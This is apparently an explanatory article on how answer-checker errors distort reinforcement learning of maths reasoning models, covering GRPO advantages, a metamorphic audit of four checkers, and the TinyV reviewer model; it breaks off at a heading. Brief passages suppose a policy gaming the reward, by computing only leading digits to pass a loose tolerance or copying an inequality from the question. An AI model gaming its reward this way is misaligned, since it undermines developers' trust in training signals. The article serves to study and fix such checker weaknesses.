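# Answer-extraction errors and credit assignment in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

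## How an answer checker's verdict becomes a training signal

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by trial and error. The model attempts questions with known answers, a program checks each attempt, and an update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics especially well because most maths questions have one short answer that a program can compare with a stored one.

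The answer checker makes mistakes because it has to find the answer inside a long stretch of free text, and the same number can be written in many ways. When it misreads a correct answer, the attempt counts as a failure, and the standard update then lowers the probability of everything in it, including sound reasoning. Some researchers try to repair the checker. Others accept its verdict and try to work out which parts of a failed attempt are to blame, a task called credit assignment. Whether credit assignment helps when the attempt was in fact correct depends a good deal on how the update uses the verdict.

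### From response to reward

For example, a training question might ask for the area of a triangle with base 5 and height 3, and the training set would store a reference answer such as 15/2. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. Sampling from that distribution produces a response, which consists of reasoning followed by a final answer. Because sampling is random, the same question yields different responses, and training depends on those differences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes sampling 16 responses to each question, 32 questions at a time. It capped each response at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the cap.

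An answer checker then scores each response. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides the checker's work into extraction, normalisation and comparison, and points out that each step can fail differently.

DeepSeek requires the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, so the checker only has to extract the text between the braces. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on reasoning over images and text, looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" instead. It then normalises the extracted text by removing stray spaces, punctuation and stock phrases like "Answer is". Finally, it runs a short ordered list of comparisons (numerical, symbolic, textual) and uses the result of the most reliable one that applies.

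If a response to the triangle question ends with `\boxed{7.5}` and the reference answer is "15/2", a checker that converts both strings to numbers accepts the response, but one that compares characters rejects it. In Xin's tests, one widely used checker rejected an otherwise matching expression because it was followed by a full stop.

The verdict is usually a single number, 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A response with reward 0 is rejected, whether or not it was wrong. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict. DeepSeek, for example, based its accuracy reward on the final answer alone, and its only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

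Developers chose these crude checks deliberately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) favours rules wherever they apply because they resist manipulation, and the DeepSeek-R1 team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them in long training runs. Rule-based checks are brittle, however, and some developers change the questions to avoid this problem. For *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University converted the answers in their maths dataset to integers. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question so that the answer became a + b + c.

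A checker can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, and the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The false-negative rate is easy to confuse with the share of rejected responses that were correct. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 38.5% in one large maths dataset, which does not mean that the checker rejected 38.5% of the correct responses.

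"Correct" here refers only to the final answer. A right answer reached through bad reasoning still counts as correct, though Gupta and Joshi note that it would be a false positive if the goal were to reward valid reasoning.

### From reward to update

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't indicate how hard the question was. An older training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, addresses this by training a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and compares each response with the others sampled for the same question. DeepSeek-R1 later combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and made RLVR popular. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

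The comparison produces an advantage, the signed weight that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a token:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the response. During the update, the training program divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability at the time of sampling. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the average of these products. This raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it is far enough from 1 (20% in a common setting), which limits how much a single batch can change a token's probability but doesn't affect whether the update pushes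 it up or down.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that if the checker accepts a share p of the group, each accepted response gets √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected response gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The penalty for a rejected response therefore depends only on the share of the group that the checker accepts. DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1 give the same values, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or stretch of the scale.

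### Three groups of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight responses and four are correct. A perfect checker accepts those four, so p is one half and the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. Now suppose the checker wrongly rejects two of the correct responses, perhaps because they gave a decimal where the reference answer is a fraction. The two correct responses it still accepts rise to +1.73 each, and the two it rejects fall from +1 to −0.58. The four wrong responses also receive −0.58 instead of −1, so the error changes every advantage in the group, including those of responses that the checker graded correctly.

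The next example is a question that the policy has mastered, with all eight responses correct. A perfect checker gives them equal rewards, so every advantage is 0. That seems right, because there is little left to learn from the question. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the eight, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty a rejected response can get in a group of eight, and the others each get +0.38.

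Finally, suppose the policy gets three right and the checker rejects all three. Every reward is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁶ in the runs in *Residual Advantage*, 2026), so all eight advantages are 0. The group gives no gradient, and the policy learns nothing from its three correct responses. Xu and colleagues saw this early in training, when their checker found no correct response for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% according to language-model labels.

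Responses to the same question are compared with the same reference answer and often use the same notation, so the checker tends to misread them together. Whole groups are therefore lost this way more often than they would be if misreadings were independent. If a checker independently misread one correct answer in ten, it would misread all three correct answers in a group only once in a thousand such groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight responses to one question, though they add that the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

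Here is what happens to one misread response as the number of correct responses in its group goes up:

| Correct responses among the eight | Advantage of the one misread response | Its advantage under a perfect checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 2 | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| 4 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 6 | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| 7 | −1.73 | +0.38 |
| 8 | −2.65 | 0 |

A single misreading brings the largest penalty on questions that the policy already solves. In the top row of the table, a rare success on a hard question loses the largest positive advantage that GRPO can assign. Both effects come largely from dividing by the standard deviation. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and dividing by a small number makes the advantage large.

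Implementation details change these numbers a little. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one used for the table and changes −2.65 to −2.47. The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) includes this correction factor. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give −0.875 to the one misread response among eight correct ones, and −0.25 to each of the two misread responses in the first example. The penalty is still larger on the solved question, by a factor of 3.5 compared with about 4.6 in standard GRPO.

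DAPO discards groups of responses with equal rewards, which provide no training signal, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. With a perfect checker, this filter removes any question the model answers correctly every time. But if the checker misreads one of the correct responses, the group looks mixed and stays in, so the only mastered questions left in the batch are those on which the checker made an error. DAPO also reports that the share of questions with every response accepted keeps growing during training, so there are more and more groups that an error could keep in the batch. Its integer answers presumably make such errors uncommon, and using the filter without them would give less protection.

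The harm done by an advantage of −2.65 depends on how closely the misread response's reasoning resembles that of the other seven. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the combined upward push on the seven accepted responses, at +0.38 each, equals the downward push on the misread one. If all eight reason in much the same way, the pushes on the reasoning roughly cancel, and the policy mainly learns to write 15/2 instead of 7.5, which is fairly harmless. If the misread response took an unusual route to the answer, nothing offsets the penalty on that route, and the policy becomes less likely to try it again. Li and colleagues rewrite the GRPO objective in a form that makes this visible, as a gap between the average probability ratio of the accepted responses and that of the rejected ones. When the checker rejects only one response, the second average is just that response's ratio.

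Gupta and Joshi conclude that random checker errors mostly slow learning down. Misreadings that occur with a particular notation are not random in their sense, because the policy can learn to avoid that notation.

### What a rejected response may contain

The unusual route causes trouble because every token gets the same weight. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, calls this "a crude approximation" that nonetheless works for shorter responses. But responses are often long. Zhang gives a range from about 500 tokens for school-level word problems to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and a misread decimal takes up only a handful of tokens.

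Credit assignment means deciding which tokens or steps of a response deserve the reward or blame for its outcome. Standard GRPO does very little of this. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, training makes correct steps in failed responses less likely and useless steps in successful ones more likely. How to assign credit well depends on why a response got a 0, and the reasons vary a lot.

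If the checker misread a correct answer, the response as a whole deserves the reward and should not be penalized.

The policy may also have reached the correct result and failed to deliver it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often this happens. They ran a small reasoning model eight times on each of 367 competition problems. Every 512 tokens, they opened a side branch that forced the model to answer immediately, without affecting the main response. In 100 of 2,936 responses (3.4%), the model gave a correct answer in a side branch within the first 2,048 tokens but ended on a wrong one. The ten problems with the most such cases accounted for 40% of them. The same model ended on a correct answer about 77% of the time on a held-out sample, so roughly one in seven wrong final answers may be of this kind.

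A length limit can also cut off a response before it reaches its answer. The DAPO researchers point out that training penalizes these responses by default, even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving them out of the update raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Gupta and Joshi report that this helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

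A policy can also finish its work without stating the result where the checker looks for it. This can be hard to distinguish from misreading. If the right answer is in the last sentence but outside the box, one can blame the policy for ignoring the format or the checker for looking only there. Xu and colleagues counted only responses that contained a box, so their 38.5% figure excludes these cases.

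The remaining rejected responses have a wrong answer but very often contain correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect responses from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in failed responses to hard problems, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. Yang's result depends on one model's judgement of where the first error was, but two separate groups found that a lot of the penalized text was correct.

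It is less clear how useful that text is. Liu and colleagues took 30 competition questions and sampled 32 responses to each. On eight of the questions all 32 failed, but when they restarted from the correct opening of a failed response, at least one of 32 continuations succeeded. Restarting also gave the model many more tries, which accounts for some of the gain. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 334 problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row. Continuations from correct openings succeeded 0.073% of the time, compared with 0.098% for fresh attempts, so the openings did not help.

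A better checker corrects the reward only for misread answers. Even a flawless checker would give 0 to a lost or wrong answer, because that is the right verdict on what the policy finally wrote. Finer credit assignment is aimed mainly at responses that contain sound steps but end in a wrong answer, and many of its methods assume that the response contains an error. A misread response need not contain one, so a method that searches for the first mistake may find nothing or may flag a correct step.

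## An audit of four answer checkers

To measure how often a checker rejects correct answers, someone normally has to review the rejected answers and decide which were correct. In a September 2026 audit, Xin avoided this step by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and having each checker compare the rewrite with the original. For example, adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` doesn't change the number, so a checker that rejects the pair has made an error. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It can also detect false positives, which occur when a rewrite changes the answer, such as by adding 1, and the checker still accepts it.

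Hugging Face had found that a standard checker accepts only about 94% of reference answers when it compares each one with itself, and it blamed the parsing of LaTeX, the markup language models use for formulas. Xin began the audit to find out which kinds of answers made up the rejected 6%.

The test set had 4,990 reference answers: 2,990 from three maths datasets and 2,000 synthetic ones, added because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the real answers. Xin applied 43 transformations to them and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, or about 77,000 each. The main results come from 31,266 rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged. The other rewrites were either deliberately wrong or made changes that a checker may not be meant to handle, such as adding a unit after the number.

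Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source checking library. One looks only for LaTeX and the other only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third, a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeekMath code, cleans up both answers and compares the characters. The fourth checks in turn whether the answers are identical strings, whether they are numbers that match within a tolerance, and whether they are equivalent under symbolic algebra, using the Python library SymPy.

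### How each stage fails

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* first extracts the answer. According to its documentation, it works through a list of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches several times, the library starts with the last match and normally returns the first one it can convert into a SymPy expression. Older checkers were much stricter. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes one that looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and found no answer in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars".

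Normalisation is supposed to remove differences that don't change the answer. Both Math-Verify settings in the audit rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a line break followed it. The plain-expression setting also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which is the same fraction in larger type.

The checker may then have to parse the cleaned string into a mathematical object. The old leaderboard checker couldn't parse `100%`, a matrix or a union of two intervals. It parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0, which is arguably worse than a crash because the checker then compares the wrong object.

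Comparison can fail even when both answers are readable. The old checker did not recognise 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal, or 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5, or {1} ∪ {1,4} and {1,4}. Math-Verify handles all three, but in Xin's tests its LaTeX setting still rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. In the same tests, the string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of rewritten roots.

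### Acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that it should be able to handle. On that basis, acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin describes this as a spread "on identical inputs", but the four rates have different denominators, because the string normaliser is excused from sets and unreduced fractions and the plain-expression setting from five kinds of rewrite. Xin lists the rejection rates for the excused kinds separately, so it is possible to put them back in:

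| Checker | Rewrites it should handle | Accepted, of those | Accepted, of all 31,266 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The spread gets a little wider, and the string normaliser loses its lead. Much the same happens in Xin's own check without the synthetic answers, where the normaliser accepts 87.8% and the cascade 88.3%. (Xin writes that this check preserves the ordering, but the top two change places.)

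The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of all 31,266 rewrites. Nearly half of these disagreements were on forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to read. Without those forms, the settings would disagree on about 36% of the remaining rewrites. That is still a lot for one library, and it supports Xin's recommendation that researchers report the checker, its version and its extraction settings along with any benchmark score.

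It is less clear that anyone would use either setting alone. Xin calls LaTeX-only extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation lists both settings together as the default and recommends the pair for model outputs. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* (2025) shows that the chip maker's training program uses both. Xin did not test the combination. Going by the published rates, about 86% of the rewrites were accepted by at least one of the two settings, so combining them might come close to the other two checkers.

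### Full stops and missing dollar signs

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. Xin concludes that the errors come mostly from careless string cleaning, which is easy to fix, rather than from difficult mathematical grammar.

The 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of rewrites in the test. Of the 31,266 rewrites, 15,704 changed only whitespace or punctuation, while only 634 rewrote sets. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites, almost the same as its rejection rate for sets. If the nine kinds of rewrite had been equally common, whitespace and punctuation would account for about 40% of the failures. Equal numbers wouldn't be realistic either, because sets are rare in the real datasets.

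The corresponding figure for the plain-expression setting is 74.1%, but it is also affected by how Xin decided what a checker should handle. Xin went by the type of rewrite, not the type of answer, so the whitespace tests for this setting include LaTeX answers such as `\frac{1}{2}.`, which a plain-expression search isn't designed to read even without the full stop. Xin gives no acceptance rate for unaltered answers, which would have separated failures caused by the rewrite from failures caused by the LaTeX.

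It is also unclear whether the audit used the LaTeX setting correctly. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that LaTeX must be placed between delimiters, such as a pair of dollar signs, or inside `\boxed{}`. Without them, `x = 1` "will not extract anything". Other developers handle this in their own code. NVIDIA puts every reference answer in a box before parsing it, and CAMEL-AI's math verifier, which is also built on the library, has an option to wrap LaTeX. The example strings in Xin's paper have no delimiters, and the paper doesn't mention adding any.

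The LaTeX setting should have rejected nearly everything if the inputs had no delimiters, but it accepted 79.9%, including `\left(a+5\right)\left(b+2\right)` as a match for `(a+5)(b+2)`. The library seems to make some exceptions, since Hugging Face shows it extracting `\frac{1}{9}` without delimiters, but that example is a fraction, not a product of brackets. Most likely, Xin's program added delimiters that the paper's examples leave out.

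In that case it matters where the program put them. The documentation lists a pair of single dollar signs as a delimiter for single-line expressions. If the program added a line break to the answer and then wrapped the result, the break would have ended up between the dollar signs, where the library may not be able to match it. Models rarely write that, since they normally close the formula before adding a full stop or starting a new line. So some of the whitespace failures may come from how the test built its inputs, though this doesn't obviously explain the failures with full stops, which the library is supposed to strip. Xin has released the code, so anyone who wants to rely on the 93.0% can check this.

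Either way, the result probably has little bearing on training setups that ask for a boxed answer, because a full stop at the end of the sentence falls outside the braces. The audit provides the least information about boxed answers, although they are the format that matters most for reinforcement learning. Its headline figures exclude them. Xin classed them as inputs that a checker may or may not be meant to handle and reported them separately. The string normaliser accepted none of them and the LaTeX setting accepted 75.1%. There were 19,952 boxed inputs, almost exactly four for each reference answer, so 75.1% is about what we would see if one way of boxing always failed and the other three worked, but the paper gives no breakdown.

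### Rejecting an answer and returning no verdict

The cascade rejected no correct rewrites, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because SymPy could not parse the string. This happened with every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction (such as 12/36 for 1/3). Xin ran each comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would get credit for rejecting them all.

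The cascade and the string normaliser fail on nearly the same answers, although Xin is right that they fail for opposite reasons, the cascade by crashing and the normaliser by rejecting. The published counts imply that the normaliser rejected practically all of the roughly 4,000 rewrites on which the cascade gave no verdict, and only about 100 others.

A checker crash and a false rejection may have the same effect on the policy. In NVIDIA's training code, an exception or a timeout in the checker becomes a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. The difference matters more to a developer, because a crash leaves a trace, while a false rejection looks exactly like a correct one. The training program could therefore drop a response that crashed the checker from the group or pass it to a second checker.

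### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade's numerical comparison allows a relative error of one in ten thousand, presumably so that rounded decimals can match exact values. In effect, it accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

If the reference answer is 500, the margin is 0.05, so 501 fails. At 10,000 the margin reaches 1, so 10,001 passes. At a million, anything within 100 passes. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted the rest. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287.

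The cascade accepted 16.0% of these wrong answers, but that rate depends only on how many of the reference answers were large. The error can't occur on AIME problems, whose answers stop at 999, but it would occur every time on counting problems with large answers, where being off by one is a common mistake. A policy could also learn to work out only the first few digits, though nobody has shown this happening.

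The fix is to compare whole numbers without a tolerance. In the code review for the method behind Math-Verify, its developer hynky1999 (2025) describes comparing two plain numbers this way, with separate support for rounding so that 0.333333 still matches 1/3.

### From rewrites to training

An expression with the right value isn't always a correct answer, though Xin assumes it is by calling every rejection of an equivalent rewrite a proven false negative. hynky1999 points out that if a question asks for the value of an integral and the model answers with the integral itself, the checker evaluates it and accepts. Hugging Face made Math-Verify reject some equivalent answers on purpose. If the reference answer is an interval, an inequality describing the same interval fails by default, because a policy could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. Hugging Face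 also recommends turning off some of the library's repairs when it is used as a reward, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX.

Most of Xin's rewrites are too superficial for this objection to matter. For example, a checker shouldn't reject an answer because of a line break. The objection is stronger for unreduced fractions, which make up 52% of the cascade's failures, since a question may well ask for lowest terms. More generally, Xin acknowledges that which inputs a checker should handle is a matter of judgement, and published the full list of these judgements so that others can contest them.

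The audit's rates also don't estimate how often a checker misreads a model's answers, because each rewrite counts once, however rarely a model would produce it. A model that always writes plain integers might never trigger most of these errors, while one that often uses an unusual notation might trigger the same error constantly. The plain-expression setting rejected 46.2% of the rewrites it should handle, which is higher than the false-negative rate of near 38% that earlier work found among real outputs. The audit's rates therefore can't in general be a lower bound on that rate, although Xin suggests they are. *TinyV* is better evidence on frequency because it examined rejected responses from actual models.

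Xin trained no model, so we can only infer how these errors affect learning. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, while a policy's outputs change as it learns. The errors in the audit are deterministic, meaning the same string always gets the same verdict, so the policy can learn to avoid some of them, for example by leaving out the full stop. Avoiding them is harder when the question dictates the form of the answer. If the answer is a set and the checker can't parse sets, the checker rejects every correct response.

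### Extraction in full responses

The audit hardly tested whether the checkers can find an answer at the end of a long response, because it gave them short, isolated answers. Evidence from model evaluations suggests that failing to find the answer is a large source of error. When Hugging Face replaced its old leaderboard checker with Math-Verify and rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard maths problems, scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Better extraction, parsing and comparison all contributed to this gain. But the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, and Hugging Face attributes this to extraction, because these models usually put their answers in a box and the old checker couldn't read boxed answers.

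*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, isolates the effect of extraction more cleanly. Its MATH benchmark evaluation first looked for answers in a fixed closing sentence, but models often ignored that format even after seeing worked examples of it. The researchers then also looked for the last answer in a particular bracketed format and the text between the last two dollar signs. This sometimes raised a model's score by up to 10 points, with no change to the model.

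Ten points is the top of the range, and it comes from scoring finished models. A policy in training gets a reward each time it happens to use the expected format, so it should learn the format and lose fewer points over time. How fast it learns depends on how often it uses the format at first, because a group in which every response misses the format gives no gradient.

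## TinyV: recovering correct answers rejected in training

Xin's audit did not show how often checkers misread the answers that models actually write. Xu and colleagues had measured this in May 2025 on responses from a reasoning model. They then trained a small language model, TinyV, to review the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, and tested whether policies learn more when trained with it.

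### 87,000 correct answers among the rejections

The measurement used Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 maths problems with reference answers. The researchers sampled four responses to each problem from a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and scored them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses with a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected answer with the reference. Both models accepted 87,000 of these answers (38.5%), and the researchers counted only those as correct.

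The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake, which suggests that few of the answers they counted as correct were wrong. They report no similar check of the other 139,000, which may include correct answers that one or both models missed. Because an answer counted only if both models judged it correct, the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

The 38% figure is a share of rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as "over 38% of model-generated responses". Four responses to each of 250,000 problems makes about a million, so the checker wrongly rejected roughly 9% of all responses. If every response had a boxed answer and every accepted answer was correct, the model gave about 861,000 correct answers and the checker rejected 10% of them. This false-negative rate would be somewhat higher if many responses had no box. The estimate agrees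 with other measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected, including one of 10.4% on a standard set of 500 maths problems. The rate of near 38% that Xin cites from a different paper may come from the same confusion about the denominator.

The 38.5% also depends on how often the model is right. With a false-negative rate of 10%, about 9% of the rejected responses would be correct for a model that is right half the time, and about two thirds would be correct for a model that is right 95% of the time. So as a policy improves on its training questions, a rejected response becomes more likely to be correct, even if the checker gets no worse.

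The checker's 87,000 errors were also concentrated on certain questions. They affected only 40,000 questions, with an average of more than two errors among the four responses to each. If the errors had been independent, they would have been spread over about 76,000 questions.

### Words, formats and notation

To find out why the checker rejected these answers, the researchers drew up a list of 31 causes in seven groups and had Grok-3-mini assign the affected questions to them. These are examples from each group:

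| Kind of difference | Reference answer | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Form of the expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of the number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Natural language was the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. In Xin's audit, by contrast, whitespace and punctuation caused most of one checker's failures. Better string cleaning would fix some of the formatting errors but few of the language ones. In one problem, the question is whether a clock that is a minute slow or a stopped clock shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the model answered "stopped", which a checker can accept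 only if it interprets the question.

A set of Chinese school problems had the highest share of misread answers among its rejections, at over 50%. One problem asks for the rents of two kinds of room. The reference answer is again a sentence, while the model gave two amounts in yuan with the letters A and B.

Some of these answers are debatable. The answer 85.71 only approximates 600/7, and another example accepts 1.3% for 1.27%. Xu and colleagues also count it as an error to reject an inequality given in place of an interval, which Math-Verify is designed to do. They asked the two language models whether an answer was "essentially correct", and the hand check presumably used the same standard. A stricter standard would give a count below 87,000, but it's hard to say how far below, because Xu and colleagues plot the categories without discussing how many cases are debatable.

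### Twenty per cent of training responses

Xu and colleagues next studied how these errors affect training. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions from Big-Math. Training made twelve passes over the set, and the policy sampled eight responses per question each time. Prime Verifier assigned the rewards, and the researchers later used language models to relabel the responses and find its errors.

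On average the checker misread about 20% of the responses, compared with 9% in the first measurement. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers picked questions that the DeepSeek model had answered correctly in only one of four attempts, apparently as judged by the checker itself. Such a question may be hard, or it may have an answer that the checker can't read, so selecting questions this way raises the share of misread responses. Anyone who filters a dataset for difficulty by measured pass rate runs the same risk.

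By the end of training, the checker had misread at least one response on 46.7% of the questions for one model and 50.5% for the other. The paper suggests that errors accumulate as the policy tries new answer formats. But these percentages are cumulative, so they can only rise, and they are strikingly low given that each question received 96 responses over the twelve passes. If the checker misread 20% of responses overall and the errors were spread evenly, practically all the questions would have been affected. About half never were, so the checker must have misread around 40% of the responses to the others.

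Early in training, 50% of the questions seemed to have no correct response. Relabelling reduced this to 35%, so three in ten of the questions that seemed to have no correct response had at least one. In a batch of 128 questions, this means about 19 groups of responses are wasted per step, and these tend to contain rare correct answers to hard questions.

The researchers summarise this with prompt efficiency, the share of questions whose eight responses have mixed rewards. It was higher under the relabelled rewards throughout, but the gap narrowed later in training. This doesn't mean that the harm faded, because the checker's errors can also raise prompt efficiency. If the model answers a question correctly all eight times but the checker misreads one response, the question counts as efficient and passes DAPO's filter. Relabelling makes the group all-correct and lowers the measure. Such groups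 are more common late in training, which can narrow the gap.

### The theorem on slower learning

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They compare two idealised training runs, one with perfect rewards and one in which the checker rejects some correct answers. They measure how much each update changes the policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one. They call this step-wise learnability and treat a larger value as better learning. They prove that the value is larger at every step in the run with perfect rewards.

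The theorem relies on three conditions. The share of responses that earn the reward must always be higher in the run with perfect rewards, it must rise at every step of that run, and it must never double in a single step. (The proof uses the last condition, but the theorem's statement leaves it out.)

For the effect of an update, the proof borrows a model from Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The model assumes that training carries each update through to its optimum, with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. An update then multiplies the probability of every accepted response by one factor and that of every rejected response by another. Nothing changes except the overall acceptance rate, so the KL divergence reduces to a formula with two numbers in it:

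D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the acceptance rate before the update and q is the rate after it.

The proof takes two successive acceptance rates from the perfect run, lowers both by the same amount until they match the rates in the other run, and concludes that D decreases throughout. This works only if the gap between the runs is the same at both steps. But then the acceptance rate rises equally fast in both runs, which is an odd assumption for a theorem about slower learning.

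The proof also contains an algebra mistake. If an update leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, D is 0, whether the rate is 20% or 60%. Lowering the before and after rates by the same amount should therefore leave D at 0, but the derivative in the proof is positive at such points because it includes a term that should cancel.

The mistake matters because the opposite result is possible. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers are correct at the start and the checker misreads a third of those, so it accepts 20%. With β = 5, Mroueh's formula raises the acceptance rate to 39.9% in the perfect run and to 29.2% in the run with misreadings. D is 0.0211 for the perfect run and 0.0220 for the run with misreadings, the reverse of the order in the theorem. Starting rates of 80% and 60% give the same order as this example.

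The example also violates the assumption that success rises at every step, because a second update lowers the perfect run's success rate from 39.9% to 39.2%. In Mroueh's model, each update reweights the starting policy instead of building on the previous update. The combined push on accepted and rejected responses is weakest when the acceptance rate is one half, so on a hard question, the first success makes the next push smaller.

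Even a sound proof would show little about learning, because D measures only how far the policy moved, and a policy also moves when it is learning to avoid a notation. In Mroueh's analysis, the success rate settles at a fixed value above where it started. D is 0 from then on, so a policy that has finished improving has the lowest possible learnability by this measure.

The term comes from *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which uses it differently, to mean the distance between the starting policy and the best policy that training could reach from it. The paper uses this distance to choose questions and ties it to p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. False negatives can raise p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. If a policy solves a question 90% of the time but the checker accepts only 60% of its responses,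 p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.24, although the policy has no more to learn.

The theorem is therefore best set aside. The lost groups are much better evidence that false negatives slow training, and they don't depend on the theorem.

### A small model that reviews rejections

The two large language models that labelled the responses would be too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce their labels. They collected 638,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label. Some were the rejected responses from Big-Math. For the rest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote variants of answers with different LaTeX, rounded numbers or equivalent expressions, and language models labelled those too. The final training set had 159,000 examples, half of them with correct answers.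 TinyV learned from these to output "True" or "False".

TinyV receives the question and the two answers but not the reasoning. Prime Verifier still extracts the answer from the box, so TinyV can correct errors in normalisation and comparison but cannot recover a correct answer written outside the box.

By default, Xu and colleagues' published code runs TinyV only on answers that the rules have rejected, though it can also use TinyV for every verdict. The default is mainly meant to save computation. Rechecking accepted answers would also find few errors, since at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. If TinyV overturns a rejection, the reward becomes 1 before GRPO compares the group, which also corrects the advantages of the other seven responses.

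The reviews added about 6% to the time per training step. A version of TinyV that writes out an analysis before its verdict produced policies of similar quality, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

### Where the gains are

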